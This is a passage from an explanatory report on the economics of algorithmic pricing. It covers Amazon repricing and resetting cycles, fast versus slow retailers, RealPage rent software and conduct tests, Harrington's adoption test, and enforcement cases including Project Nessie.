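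These rules run unattended, sometimes for too long. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon booksellers offering the same book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the rival set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27 percent, until the book was listed at nearly $24 million.

Repricing software is easy to get. Calzolari and Hanspach found 185 products from 130 firms. Half had no published fee. Among the rest, the median monthly fee for a small shop was €197 for products priced in euros and $75 for those priced in dollars. Amazon offers its own simple tool for free. About half of the 185 products let sellers target or ignore particular competitors.

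Vendors described 55 percent of the products as using AI but only 27 percent as self-learning, and Calzolari and Hanspach couldn't check either claim. Bramante, whose doctoral thesis includes a field experiment with commercial repricers, found that they were often less sophisticated than expected, though even simple ones could behave collusively under some market conditions. The evidence from marketplaces is therefore mostly about fixed rules, with little about self-learning software.

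### Sellers who start repricing cut their prices

Musolff's data contain 1.3 billion notifications about roughly 860,000 products, from August 2018 to March 2020. The main method is an event study, which tracks each offer's price from before its seller switched the software on until some weeks afterwards. It compares the price with its earlier level and removes price movements shared across offers on the same date. Prices were flat in the two weeks before activation, so the sellers hadn't already begun to cut them.

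The table gives results for 27,314 offers, relative to three days before activation. Price changes are differences in logarithms, which slightly overstate percentage falls.

| Days since activation | Seller's own price | Buy-box price | Seller's share of time in the buy box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1% | +0.1% | +5.7 points |
| 5 | −9.2% | −1.4% | +9.9 points |
| 15 | −12.7% | −4.6% | +11.3 points |
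| 30 | −14.7% | −6.2% | +9.5 points |
| 60 | −16.7% | −9.5% | +9.1 points |

Musolff summarises the effect as a 16.93 percent cut by sellers who start repricing and a 9.67 percent fall in market prices.

Before they turned on the repricing software, these sellers charged about 9 percent more than the buy-box price and held the buy box about a quarter of the time. Much of their later price cut closed that gap. The buy-box price didn't move on the first day because the software cut prices only as far as it had to, but it fell over the following weeks, presumably as rivals responded.

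The sudden drop on the first day is hard to attribute to anything but the software. The software's role in the slower fall in market prices is less certain, because other things can change in two months. For example, a seller may buy a repricer because they expect tougher competition, in which case prices would have fallen anyway.

It is also unclear whether the sellers gained. Musolff had sales and cost data for only 4,035 offers. Among these, the price cut was much smaller and not statistically significant, and sales and profits fell, according to the study's online appendix. Musolff warns that sellers who report their costs to the repricing company are unusually sophisticated and don't represent the rest.

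### Resetting

Two sellers who both undercut by a cent soon push each other down to their minimum prices. To prevent this, repricing companies offer "resetting", in which the software regularly raises the price to a high level to try to get rivals to follow.

In Musolff's illustration, two sellers with no costs offer an identical product. Buyers purchase only from the cheaper seller, and the number of units they buy is 20 minus that seller's price in euros. A monopolist would charge €10 and earn €100 per turn. The sellers take turns repricing. Seller A's software undercuts Seller B by €1, but resets to €16 when undercutting would bring its own price to €4. Seller B's software always undercuts Seller A by €1.

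A starts at €16. B goes to €15, A to €14, B to €13, and so on until B charges €5. A's next step would be €4, so it jumps back to €16. B sells at €5 for one more turn, then charges €15 because its rule is to be €1 cheaper than A, and the cycle starts again.

Over the 12 turns of a cycle, buyers pay €9.58 on average, almost the monopoly price. The sellers together earn €1,065, or 89 percent of what a monopolist would. B earns €605 and A only €460, because A makes no sales at each reset. But if A stopped resetting, the two would undercut each other down to cost and A would earn nothing.

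B's seller never asked for higher prices, but B's rule is to stay just below the cheapest rival, so its price rises and falls with that rival's. Musolff calls the result tacit collusion, though it works without punishment. The repricing tools give A no way to punish B for cutting too far, and A doesn't need one as long as B undercuts only slightly. Unlike the fuel stations in the previous section, the sellers never wait near cost for each other to raise prices, because A always resets first.

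Real price cycles can be quick and shallow. In one example, Amazon and an independent seller competed over a running shoe, and each responded to the other's price changes in about three or four minutes. The price cycled every 1.7 hours and moved by only ten cents. Yet the independent seller's potential margin at the average price was 35 percent, even though the two sold an identical product. Day-long cycles usually reset to a high price at around 4 a.m., when few people are shopping and the increase loses few sales.

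Sellers are more likely to use resetting where competition is fierce, so comparing products with and without it would be misleading. Musolff first got around this by comparing days when a scheduled reset happened with days when it failed because the repricing company's system was overloaded, mostly by activity on unrelated products. On days when the reset happened, the resetting seller's price was 7.7 percent higher and the buy-box price was 1.9 percent higher. Competitors' prices were 1.2 percent higher, so rivals do follow, but only part of the way on any given day.

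In the published article, Musolff found that after a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent. The limit on the number of competitors fits the theory, because two sellers who both undercut the cheapest offer keep reacting to each other and ignore the one who has jumped to €16. Sellers who leave their prices alone disrupt the strategy less, because they only limit how high prices can rise in the cycle.

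Resetting was still uncommon. Products had a cycling offer only a few percent of the time under a deliberately strict definition, which required at least four consecutive cycles of seven or more steps each. Musolff warns that cycling and prices could rise significantly if the available repricing tools stay the same and more sellers start resetting.

The records show what the software did, but not why a seller chose a setting. A seller who ticks "reset to maximum" may hope to raise prices across the market, or may have accepted the vendor's suggestion without much thought. Vendors are more explicit about the aim. RepricerExpress advertised that overnight resets can "help drive prices back up across all competition". An opinion piece in The Sling quotes other vendors that promise to "avoid price wars" and to "look to raise prices 24/7" once the seller has the buy box.

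### Fast and slow retailers of allergy drugs

Large retailers, unlike most marketplace sellers, set prices on their own websites, and some update them much faster than others. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They identify the retailers only by letter when reporting results.

| Retailer | When it can change prices | Average price for identical products, compared with A |
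|---|---|---|
| A | several times an hour | – |
| B | several times an hour | 6.6% higher |
| C | once a day, early in the morning | 9.6% higher |
| D | once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. In weeks when D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 13 percent more often over the next three days than it otherwise would have, and B did so 34 percent more often. These extra changes came after D's and not before, which makes it less likely that all three were responding to the same news.

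In Brown and MacKay's model, both sellers charge more when one of them can reprice faster than the other, and the increase can be large. Speed can therefore hurt customers even though faster retailers charge less than slower ones. Suppose that two sellers have no costs and that each sells 100 packs a week when their prices are equal. A seller loses one sale for every cent its price is above its rival's, and gains one for every cent below. If both set their prices at the same moment, the competitive price is €1.00, and each sells 100 packs and earns €100 a week.

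Now suppose that one seller can reprice at any time and the other only once a week. The fast seller earns the most by pricing halfway between the slow seller's price and €1.00. If the slow seller raises its price to €1.10 and the fast one stays at €1.00, the slow one sells 90 packs and earns €99, so the increase doesn't pay. But the fast seller will raise its price to €1.05, and the slow seller will then sell 95 packs and earn €104.50.

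The slow seller therefore keeps raising its price until it reaches €1.50, where it earns €112.50. The fast seller charges €1.25 and earns €156.25. Neither has colluded, since each does what is best for itself given how the other will behave. MacKay and Brown warned Britain's competition authority that a fast algorithm can look competitive because its owner charges less, even though it raises prices at all firms.

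The effect is smaller when customers can respond to higher prices by not buying. In this example, any customer who leaves one seller goes to the other. In the first section's cable market, some customers bought nothing when both prices rose, so the same mechanism raised the slow seller's price by less than 4 percent. The effect also depends on how quickly the fast seller responds. The fast drug retailers took two or three days to respond to a weekly price change. If the fast seller in the example responds halfway through the week instead of at once, the prices are €1.20 and €1.10.

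If the slow seller could reprice as fast as its rival, and neither could commit to a rule, the price would go back to €1.00 and the slow seller would lose the extra €12.50. But suppose both commit to rules that depend on each other's prices, with each charging €1 plus a third of the rival's price. Both end up at €1.50, the monopoly price in this example, and neither can gain by changing its price. If one seller cut its price by 30 cents, the other would cut by only 10 cents, but that is just enough to remove any gain from the first cut. Rules like these don't look like a threat, and a competition authority that read the code might find nothing suspicious.

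Brown and MacKay fitted a model with five sellers to the allergy-drug market and estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent, compared with simultaneous price setting. These figures come from a simulation, and nobody observed the same market without fast software. The five sellers also differ in much besides speed. Brown and MacKay compared packs that differed only in the number of tablets and concluded that shipping and distribution costs were not a main cause of the price gaps. They acknowledge that differences in demand could be. A customer who orders from a pharmacy chain's website may care less about price than one who searches Amazon.

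In their later work on "algorithmic coercion", the fast seller keeps the same pricing rule for a long time. In an example where the competitive price is €1.00 and joint profits are highest at €2.00, the fast seller charges €1.93 as long as its slow rival charges €2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the software switches at once to its most profitable reply. The rival can do no better than charge €2.15, even though it then earns only about 1 percent more than under competition, while the fast seller earns 61 percent more.

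Brown and MacKay report that in simulations, a rival that sets prices by a learning rule soon reaches the same outcome. They also note that a marketplace can decide how often its sellers may reprice and with what software. A marketplace that cares more about its sellers' profits than about its customers could soften competition by letting some sellers reprice faster than others.

All this is theory. MacKay told the American broadcaster WTOP, for *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more* (2026), that the research hadn't explored which companies use the practice. (A later section covers Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing program that American regulators have challenged in court.)

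### Two algorithms on Bol.com

In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi (2021) followed the prices of about 2,800 popular products for more than two months on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. Philip Hanspach joined them for a later version. According to Calzolari and Hanspach, its figures suggest that more than half the sellers may use pricing algorithms.

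The effect of algorithms on prices depended on how many sellers a product had. Buy-box prices were particularly high when two algorithms competed on a product with a medium number of sellers. With many sellers, algorithms lowered the price. Algorithmic sellers were also more likely to win the buy box, so customers who didn't look further were more likely to pay a price set by an algorithm.

Algorithms also lowered prices on products with only one seller. Wieting and Sapi explain this by the limits of manual pricing. A manager with a large catalogue can't adjust every price individually and will leave some too high to maximize the shop's profit. Software can correct those prices. The German fuel study, by contrast, found no change at stations without a local competitor. A fuel station sells only a few products, so its manager has less need for software to adjust prices.

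Otherwise the two studies agree that prices are highest where algorithms face each other and competition is limited. Wieting and Sapi call their result consistent with collusion and identify several pricing patterns that economists often associate with it. But Calzolari and Hanspach note that simple rules can generate these patterns. If one of two algorithms undercuts and the other resets, prices would be high, and additional undercutters would bring them down again.

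The Bol.com study had no data on what kind of software each seller used. It therefore can't distinguish a resetting rule from two fixed rules that soften competition in the way Brown and MacKay describe, or from programs that have learned not to undercut. Sellers also choose which products to automate. If they choose products with already high margins, part of the difference would have existed without the software.

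### How prices can fall first and rise later

Musolff's two main findings are that repricing lowers market prices by 9.67 percent and that resetting raises them by 11.4 percent. These are consistent because they describe different stages of adoption. When most sellers still set prices by hand, a seller with a repricer can undercut them and take the buy box, and few rivals respond quickly. Undercutting is then the best use of the software, and prices fall. As more sellers buy the software, undercutters increasingly compete with each other and drive their margins towards zero. Resetting then becomes profitable, and prices recover.

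How far prices recover is less certain. If a market experienced both effects in full, a price of €100 would fall to €90.33 and then rise to €100.63, about where it began. This is only a rough guide because the estimates come from different sets of products, but they don't show that repricing software has left customers worse off overall. The prediction that prices will rise well above their old level comes from Musolff's model, not from these estimates.

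Even in the model, the average price across all products stays well below the monopoly price. High prices need one seller of each kind. Two undercutters compete the price down to cost, and so do two resetters, because neither can rely on the other to follow. If sellers meet in random pairs and a share *s* of them are undercutters, then the share of pairs with one of each is 2*s*(1 − *s*). The average price is

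cost + 2*s*(1 − *s*) × (monopoly price − cost).

The share of mixed pairs is highest, at one half, when there are as many undercutters as resetters. With a cost of €0 and a monopoly price of €10, the average price is then €5. If 80 percent are undercutters, it is €3.20. Whether prices rise depends on how competitive the market was before anyone had software. The forecast also assumes that vendors don't invent better rules. A tool that could recognise another resetter and take turns with it would remove the main limit on prices in the model.

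New sellers could hold prices down as well. If resetting makes a product more profitable, it should attract more sellers, and a single additional undercutter can be enough to stop the cycle. But an entrant who knows that the existing sellers' software will match any low price within minutes has less to gain from entering. These studies can't show which effect is stronger, because Musolff's event study follows offers for little more than two months after activation, the Bol.com data cover a similar period, and Brown and MacKay's data cover the same five retailers throughout.

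## Testing for coordination in apartment rents

American landlords who automate their rents usually leave the calculation to a vendor, whereas most of the online sellers in the previous section chose their own repricing rules. Until 2017, nearly all of these landlords used one of two programs. Calder-Wang and Kim asked whether competing buildings with the same program were priced as if they had one owner. They knew which program each building used, information that Assad and colleagues lacked for German fuel stations. But no public source shows what it costs a landlord to let an apartment, so they couldn't calculate margins and had to infer the costs with a conduct test.

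### What rent-setting software does

Owners of large apartment buildings often hire a management company to set rents, sign leases and arrange repairs. In the early 2000s, some vendors of property-management software began to recommend rents as well. RealPage sold a program called YieldStar, and a competitor sold Lease Rent Options (LRO) until RealPage bought it in December 2017. A third program, from Yardi, covered about 1 percent of the apartments in the study.

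The software recommends a rent for each type of apartment and length of lease. According to RealPage, it relies mainly on the building's own supply and demand, and much less on competitors' rents. But it also uses pooled, anonymised rent data to estimate how strongly renters react to a price change. Managers can accept or review the recommendations, and reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of them.

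RealPage disclosed that in 2023 YieldStar and its successor covered 6.7 percent of rental homes in American metropolitan areas, and LRO another 3.7 percent. Together the products covered about 4.2 million homes, or a tenth of all rentals, and about 30 percent of rentals in buildings with 20 or more apartments.

### Lower rents in the recession, higher rents in the recovery

The study's rent data cover 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments in 50 metropolitan areas, and give each building's asking rents and occupancy once a year from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments used pricing software, including those of the 20 largest management companies. The hand-collected list of adopters seems fairly complete, since it contains 2.42 million apartments and RealPage's disclosures imply about 2.55 million in the same areas.

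The rent data include each building's management company only for 2019. If a company adopted the software in 2010 and took over a building in 2015, the study wrongly counts that building as an adopter from 2010 to 2015. Such errors tend to make the estimated effects too small.

Adopters' buildings are newer and more luxurious than the rest, so Calder-Wang and Kim compared each building with others in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of the rent range. They then estimated how adoption changed rents and occupancy in each year.

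| Year | Adopters' rents, compared with non-adopters | Adopters' occupancy, compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | −3.8% | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| 2010 | −0.7% (not significant) | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| 2012 | +0.7% (weakly significant) | −0.5 points |
| 2015 | +2.7% | −0.7 points |
| 2018 | +2.0% | −0.5 points (weakly significant) |

As the first section explained, landlords whose software responds to the market should charge less than other landlords in a slump and keep their buildings fuller, while landlords whose software coordinates rents should charge more. The lower rents in 2009 are therefore evidence of responsive pricing. In a recovery both mechanisms raise rents, so either or both could account for the 2.7 percent higher rents in 2015.

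The rent cut in 2009 is better established than the rise in occupancy. Calder-Wang and Kim also instrumented for adoption with the software's spread in other cities where the same management company operates. With this instrument, the estimated rent gap in 2009 grew to about 16 percent, which seems too large to take literally, and the gain in occupancy disappeared. Rents at adopters' buildings also fell further in cities where unemployment rose more, as would be expected if pricing was responsive.

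But only a tenth of apartments had the software in 2009. Even software designed to coordinate could have done little with so few buildings, so the recession doesn't show what would happen in a downturn today.

### Neighbourhoods with the same software

Calder-Wang and Kim next compared adopters across census tracts, which are small neighbourhoods. They estimated that if the share of a tract's apartments on the same software went from zero to 100 percent, rents would rise by about 4 percent in YieldStar buildings and 7 percent in LRO buildings, while occupancy would fall by 4 and 5.6 percentage points respectively. A more realistic increase of 20 points in the share would raise rents by about 1 percent. The share of apartments on the other program made no significant difference.

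Responsive pricing alone can't explain why rents rose while occupancy fell. A boom in demand in some neighbourhoods can't explain it either, because strong demand would fill buildings. Rising costs could explain it if they rose most where the software spread fastest.

The result for YieldStar also depends on the comparison group. When Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings only with others in the same part of the city, the rent effect halved to 2 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The drop in occupancy remained, as did both results for LRO.

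### The conduct test, step by step

The first step is to estimate demand. Calder-Wang and Kim did this for ten cities, including Atlanta, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle, from 2009 to 2019. In their model, households choose apartments according to rent, size, age and quality, and differ in how much they care about each. The occupancy data show how many people chose each building, and census surveys show what kinds of households live in what kinds of apartments.

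The main result of this step is the elasticity of demand, the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising the rent 1 percent. It is 3.26 for an average building. About 79 percent of the renters who leave move to homes outside the data, such as houses and small buildings, and the rest move to another building in the data.

The second step is to calculate the margin that each theory of pricing implies. A landlord who maximises profit from a single building sets the rent so that

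(rent − cost) / rent = 1 / elasticity.

With an elasticity of 3.26, the margin is 31 percent of the rent. The average rent at adopters' buildings in 2019 was about $1,800, so independent pricing implies a cost of about $1,250 a month. Software that maximises joint profit would also account for the profit from tenants who leave for other buildings it prices. It would therefore set a margin $25 higher on average, and the same rent would imply a cost of about $1,225.

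The third step is to check whether the implied costs vary between buildings in a believable way, since the two averages alone can't show whether pricing is independent or joint. Suppose two similar buildings use YieldStar. The first has no other YieldStar building nearby and charges $1,500. The second is next to another YieldStar building and charges $1,530. Suppose also that the demand estimates imply a margin of $460 for both if pricing is independent, and margins of $460 and $490 if it is joint. Independent pricing then implies costs of $1,040 and $1,070, while joint pricing implies a cost of $1,040 for both. Unless something explains why the second building would cost $30 more to run, joint pricing is the better explanation.

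Costs might be higher where the software is common, so the test uses only the differences in margin that can be predicted from features of competing buildings, such as their age and number of bedrooms. A similar new building across the road affects how much a landlord can charge, but shouldn't affect the cost of running the landlord's own building. The test also allows costs to differ between buildings and to rise as a building fills up.

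The last step compares how well the two theories pass this check. A statistic above 1.96 means joint profit maximisation fits significantly better, and one below −1.96 means independent pricing does.

| Comparison | Period | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Joint or independent pricing among LRO buildings | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| Joint or independent pricing among YieldStar buildings | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
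| Joint or independent pricing among all RealPage buildings after the merger | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| Joint pricing across LRO and YieldStar, or only within each | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

The paper's text gives 2.67 and 2.93 for the first two, which doesn't change the conclusion. Joint pricing fits better among buildings that use the same software. The tests found no significant evidence of coordination between the two programs, even though they competed in the same cities. This counts against the idea that independent programs learned to collude with each other. The result after the merger is unclear, perhaps because RealPage continued to run the two programs separately.

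Ordinary concentration of ownership is unlikely to explain the result. No single owner or management company has a large share in any of the ten cities. When Calder-Wang and Kim treated all buildings under the same management company as one seller, joint pricing still fitted the data better before the merger, with statistics of 2.14 and 2.21.

Those passes are fairly narrow and depend on the demand estimates. The test also shows only which of two theories fits better, so both could be wrong. Calder-Wang and Kim stress that it does not detect an act of coordination or an agreement.

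Software could produce joint pricing without anyone intending it. If a vendor raises rents at several competing buildings at once, fewer tenants will leave than if only one building had raised its rent. A vendor that uses these departures to estimate how sensitive renters are to price will underestimate it and recommend higher rents to everyone.

### Why one estimate is $25 a month and another is $70

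Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added $25 a month per apartment in 2019, about 1.4 percent of the rent, up from $14 in 2009. Across 4.2 million apartments, that comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper says $1.5 billion. In their slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026, the headline figure was $53. In the paper, that is roughly what joint pricing would add if all of RealPage's customers coordinated after the merger, but the test didn't establish that they all did.

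The $25 leaves out the effect of responsive pricing, so it isn't the software's total effect on rents. In Seattle in 2009, responsive pricing lowered adopters' rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, both raised rents.

In December 2024 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, published a much larger estimate of $70 a month, or 4 percent of the rent. The total for 2023 was $3.8 billion. Relying on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, the Council assumed that landlords coordinated and calculated what this would cost renters. It didn't test for coordination itself.

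The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* explains the method. From the 2024 version of the study, the Council took an elasticity of 4.79 for one building and 1.93 for the whole apartment market. The second is lower because renters have fewer places to go when every building raises its rent. For a group of buildings that share software, the Council drew a straight line between the two. If the software covers 25 percent of the market, the group's elasticity is

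4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93) ≈ 4.08.

Suppose a landlord acting independently would charge $1,500 a month. By the margin formula above, the landlord's cost is 1,500 × (1 − 1/4.79), or about $1,187. At the same cost, the coordinated rent is 1,187 / (1 − 1/4.08), or about $1,573. Coordination raises the rent by $73 a month.

The Council instead assumed that the observed rent was coordinated and calculated what independent landlords would have charged. This method finds an overcharge wherever landlords share software, even if they compete with each other. It can estimate how much coordination would cost renters, but it provides no evidence that landlords coordinated.

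The gap between the two estimates comes mostly from where renters go when they leave, not from the different versions of the elasticities. With the 2026 figures of 3.26 for one building and 1.30 for the market, the Council's formula gives an even larger overcharge of $127. If only 21 percent of departing renters move to another building in the data, and a quarter of those buildings share the software, then about 5 percent move to another building that uses it. Gaining so few renters adds little to the other buildings' profits, so a program that maximises joint profit would raise rents only a little. The table shows this calculation for a building that would charge $1,500 on its own.

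| Assumption | Elasticity for the software group | Coordinated rent |
|---|---|---|
| Council's method, 2024 elasticities, 25% share | 4.08 | $1,573 |
| Council's method, 2026 elasticities, 25% share | 2.77 | $1,627 |
| 21% of departing renters stay in the data, 25% share | 3.09 | $1,538 |
| 21% of departing renters stay in the data, 17% share | 3.14 | $1,525 |

The last row uses YieldStar's actual share of apartments in 2016 and gives $25, the same as Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate. The match is partly luck, since these are rough averages, but it suggests that their estimate follows from how few renters in the data move between buildings.

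If 79 percent of departing renters leave the group of buildings altogether, the elasticity for the whole group should be about 79 percent of 3.26, or 2.6, but Calder-Wang and Kim report 1.30 without explaining the difference. They may define the market-wide elasticity differently, in which case the Council's formula isn't suited to it. With 2.6 instead of 1.30, the formula gives the $1,538 in the third row, and most of the disagreement disappears.

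The Council also had only average rents and software shares for each metropolitan area, so it couldn't tell whether buildings with the same software were close competitors. Both estimates leave out rent increases by landlords without the software, who can charge more when their competitors do. If landlords using the software did coordinate, the cost to renters is probably higher than either estimate implies.

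### Better information without coordination

Pooled data can change rents even if every landlord acts independently. In the first section's cable market, suppose demand is strong but only shop A knows it. Shop B charges its usual €8, and A's best price is €8.75. If a vendor tells B what A knows, both charge €9, which is the competitive price when demand is strong. In a slump, sharing what A knows would lower both prices.

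The conduct test assumes that landlords already know the demand they face. If landlords learned most from the software's data in neighbourhoods with many similar buildings, the effect of better information could look like coordination in the test. The risk is greater because the test data start in 2009 and mostly cover a recovery, when better information would tend to raise rents.

Calder-Wang and colleagues are trying to close this gap. In a January 2026 draft, they don't assume how much landlords know about demand. They test what costs could explain the observed rents if each landlord acted independently in a single round, knowing anything from almost nothing to everything about demand. If no believable cost fits, better information alone can't explain the rents, and something like a threat of punishment must be holding them up. Some results would fall in a "gray zone", where rents could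 reflect either better information or collusion. In the abstract, they describe this method but don't say where RealPage's rents fall.

### The value of an empty apartment

Few landlords spend close to $1,250 a month on cleaning, repairs and paperwork for one apartment, so much of the cost implied by the conduct test must be what the landlord gives up by letting the apartment now. An apartment let today can't go to someone who would pay more next month. Economists call the value of keeping that chance open an option value.

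Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that software that forecasts demand more accurately should lead landlords to fill more apartments at lower rents. A landlord who is unsure about future demand has reason to hold some apartments back for a better-paying tenant, and more accurate forecasts reduce the value of waiting. The article summarises a technical paper by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. Froeb and Tschantz have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

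This prediction doesn't fit the recovery, when adopters charged more and had more empty apartments than other landlords. Better forecasts may still have had the predicted effect, but something else outweighed it.

Doane and colleagues make a stronger argument about full buildings. In February 2026, American apartments were 94.3 percent occupied. A landlord whose competitors are full doesn't need to coordinate with them, because they have no room for tenants who leave the landlord's building. Coordination then adds little to rents that are already high. They say this is why Calder-Wang and Kim found a rent increase of only about 1.5 percent, far below typical cartel overcharges.

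But buildings don't seem to be full enough for a lack of space to fully explain the low estimate. The average building in the study has 194 apartments, so at 94 percent occupancy about 11 are empty. If a building raised its rent by 1 percent, it would lose about six tenants, of whom one or two would move to another building in the data. Those other buildings could usually house them, unless the empty apartments were the wrong size. The small number of tenants who move between these buildings explains the low estimate at least as well as a lack of space does.

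Doane and colleagues also argue that sharing occupancy data can make competition fiercer. In their model, a landlord who knows that a neighbour has many empty apartments will cut rents to compete for the same tenants, and the neighbour will respond, while one who knows only average occupancy has less reason to cut them. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened in American cities.

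Option value, the value of waiting for a later tenant, matters most as a challenge to the conduct test. The test uses a static model, in which landlords don't plan for future tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim defend this by arguing that a few empty weeks cost little compared with a 12- or 24-month lease. But if the value of waiting is higher where similar buildings cluster, the test could count a real cost as a sign of coordination.

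### Managers can reject the recommendations

RealPage stresses that its recommendations aren't binding. This would be a strong objection if managers lost money by following them. But using the figures from the last row of the table above, a landlord who charges $1,525 instead of $1,500 loses only about 50 cents of profit per apartment a month. The higher rent nearly makes up for the lost tenants. Managers may not notice such a small loss, and rejecting a recommendation also takes effort. The Justice Department's complaint against RealPage, as the Council reports it, alleges that managers had to give a business reason for each floor plan. (The next section covers the case and its settlement.)

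In *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, Hunold and Werner (2025) tested whether price recommendations can coordinate sellers who are free to ignore them. They had 162 participants play sellers in groups of three. In each round, each seller chose a whole-number price from 1 to 10, and the one with the lowest price sold to all 30 customers. Some groups received no recommendations. In the others, a program recommended the same price to all three sellers, who knew it was meant to raise their joint profits.

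One version of the program recommended a price of 10 until a seller charged less. It then recommended a price of 1 for three rounds before returning to 10. In theory, this threat should work, because sellers who expect the others to follow the program do best by following it too. A softer version responded to a price cut by recommending the lowest price from the previous round, and went back to 10 once all three sellers charged the same.

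Sellers followed the recommendations only partly. When a program recommended 10, they charged about 3.5 less on average. The harsh version had no significant effect on average market prices. The soft version lowered them, because sellers could usually still gain by undercutting its punishment price, so prices spiralled downwards.

With the harsh program, prices varied widely between pools of nine participants, who took turns playing with others in their pool. Average prices in these pools ranged from 1.45 to 7.96, compared with 2.62 to 4.94 in pools with no program. Sellers more willing to punish unfair behaviour did better with the program. There were only six pools of each kind, so this pattern is less certain than the result for the overall average.

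In the experiment, a common recommendation wasn't enough to make sellers coordinate. But this is weaker evidence about apartments, because undercutting was much more tempting in the experiment. Three sellers who all charge 10 earn 100 each, and one who cuts the price to 9 earns 270. A landlord who rejects the higher rent gains 50 cents. The laboratory program's only use was to coordinate prices, while landlords also have reason to trust software that forecasts demand well. Hunold and Werner expect recommendations to have a stronger effect when sellers have other reasons to follow them.

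### A test for coordinated adoption

Even if the software raised rents, landlords may have adopted it independently. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) proposes a way to tell whether they coordinated that decision.

The test builds on his earlier model, described in the first section. In that model, a vendor that sells to firms one by one has no reason to raise the average price. But if firms agree to adopt the software together, the vendor can act as their cartel manager, and the more firms join, the more it can raise prices.

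We can see the difference by extending the cable market to many small shops. Each has the same costs and demand as before, except that its demand now depends on the average price of the other shops instead of one rival's price.

| Share of shops that adopt | Adopters' average price, independent adoption | Adopters' average price, coordinated adoption | Other shops' price, coordinated adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
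| 25% | €8 | €8.29 | €8.02 |
| 50% | €8 | €8.68 | €8.10 |
| 100% | €8 | €10 | – |

Harrington therefore recommends checking whether adopters' average price rises with the share of firms that adopt. Comparing adopters with non-adopters is less reliable, because the two may have different costs. The vendor could coordinate adoption without secret meetings, by offering the software only if enough competitors sign up or by charging each customer less as more join.

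By this test, Calder-Wang and Kim's neighbourhood comparison suggests coordinated adoption, because adopters' rents rose with the share of apartments using the same software. Harrington considers the German fuel study another example, although its data don't show which stations shared a vendor.

Demand complicates the test because, in Harrington's model, wider adoption makes prices respond more to demand even when firms adopt independently. If demand for cables is strong (19 in the sales formula), independent adopters charge €8.86 when a quarter of shops use the software and €9.50 when all do. In a slump, their prices would fall as adoption spread. An economist with data only from the boom would wrongly conclude that the shops had coordinated. Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents rose with the software's share in nearly every year, which makes independent adoption during a boom a less likely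 explanation for apartments.

Costs are also a problem, as they were in the neighbourhood comparison. If landlords adopt the software first where costs are rising, rents will rise with adoption even if the software has no effect on them.

The test also assumes that the vendor correctly judges how sensitive renters are to price. If the vendor underestimates this sensitivity because it changes many rents at once, it could make the same mistake on a larger scale as more landlords sign up. Rents would then rise with adoption, and the software would appear to be managing a cartel even though no landlord had agreed to anything. Harrington offers the test as circumstantial evidence, to be used alongside evidence of what the vendor and the landlords knew.

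## What enforcement cases show, and what the law can reach

Lawsuits can force firms to hand over emails, contracts and source code, which economists rarely see. These records could reveal what a vendor and its customers knew, which Harrington's test can't. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and firms that settle usually admit nothing. Guilty pleas and rulings on the evidence are much more informative, but cases about pricing software have produced few of either.

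### Competitors who agreed first and automated later

In April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, a former executive of an online poster shop, with fixing prices on Amazon's marketplace. Topkins agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. According to the charge, he and his competitors agreed in 2013 on prices for certain posters and on using algorithms to coordinate later price changes. He then wrote code that made his company's software follow the agreement.

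Britain's Competition and Markets Authority similarly found in 2016 that two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's British site and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The authority fined Trod £163,371 but did not fine GB eye, which had reported the cartel.

These sellers had to change their software to keep their agreements. An ordinary repricing rule undercuts the cheapest rival, so two sellers who agreed on a price but left their rules unchanged would break the agreement within minutes. Many commercial repricers let a seller ignore a particular competitor, which prevents this.

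The legal question was easy because people had made the agreement. The cases don't show that software leads sellers to coordinate when they otherwise wouldn't.

### Project Nessie

In September 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal agency that enforces American competition law, sued Amazon together with 17 states. The suit alleges, among other things, that Amazon used a pricing program called Project Nessie to predict which price increases other online shops would follow. Amazon then allegedly raised those prices and kept them up when the others followed. The FTC says Amazon switched the program on and off several times between 2015 and 2019 and gained more than $1 billion from it.

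The cable market shows why such predictions would be valuable. If shop A raises its price from €8 to €10 and B stays at €8, A's daily profit falls from €32 to €24. If B's software matches the increase, A earns €36. A failed increase costs A €8 a day, and a successful one adds €4. If both last equally long, A gains only if B follows more than two-thirds of the time. A program that identifies the products where rivals will follow avoids most of the failures. It also makes clear who should raise prices first, the obstacle in Harrington's model of tacit collusion.

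Amazon says the FTC has mischaracterised the program. It says Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, ran for a few years on some products, and was scrapped because it didn't work as intended. The two accounts differ on what prices would have been without the program. Amazon's records of costs and of rivals' reactions could help answer that.

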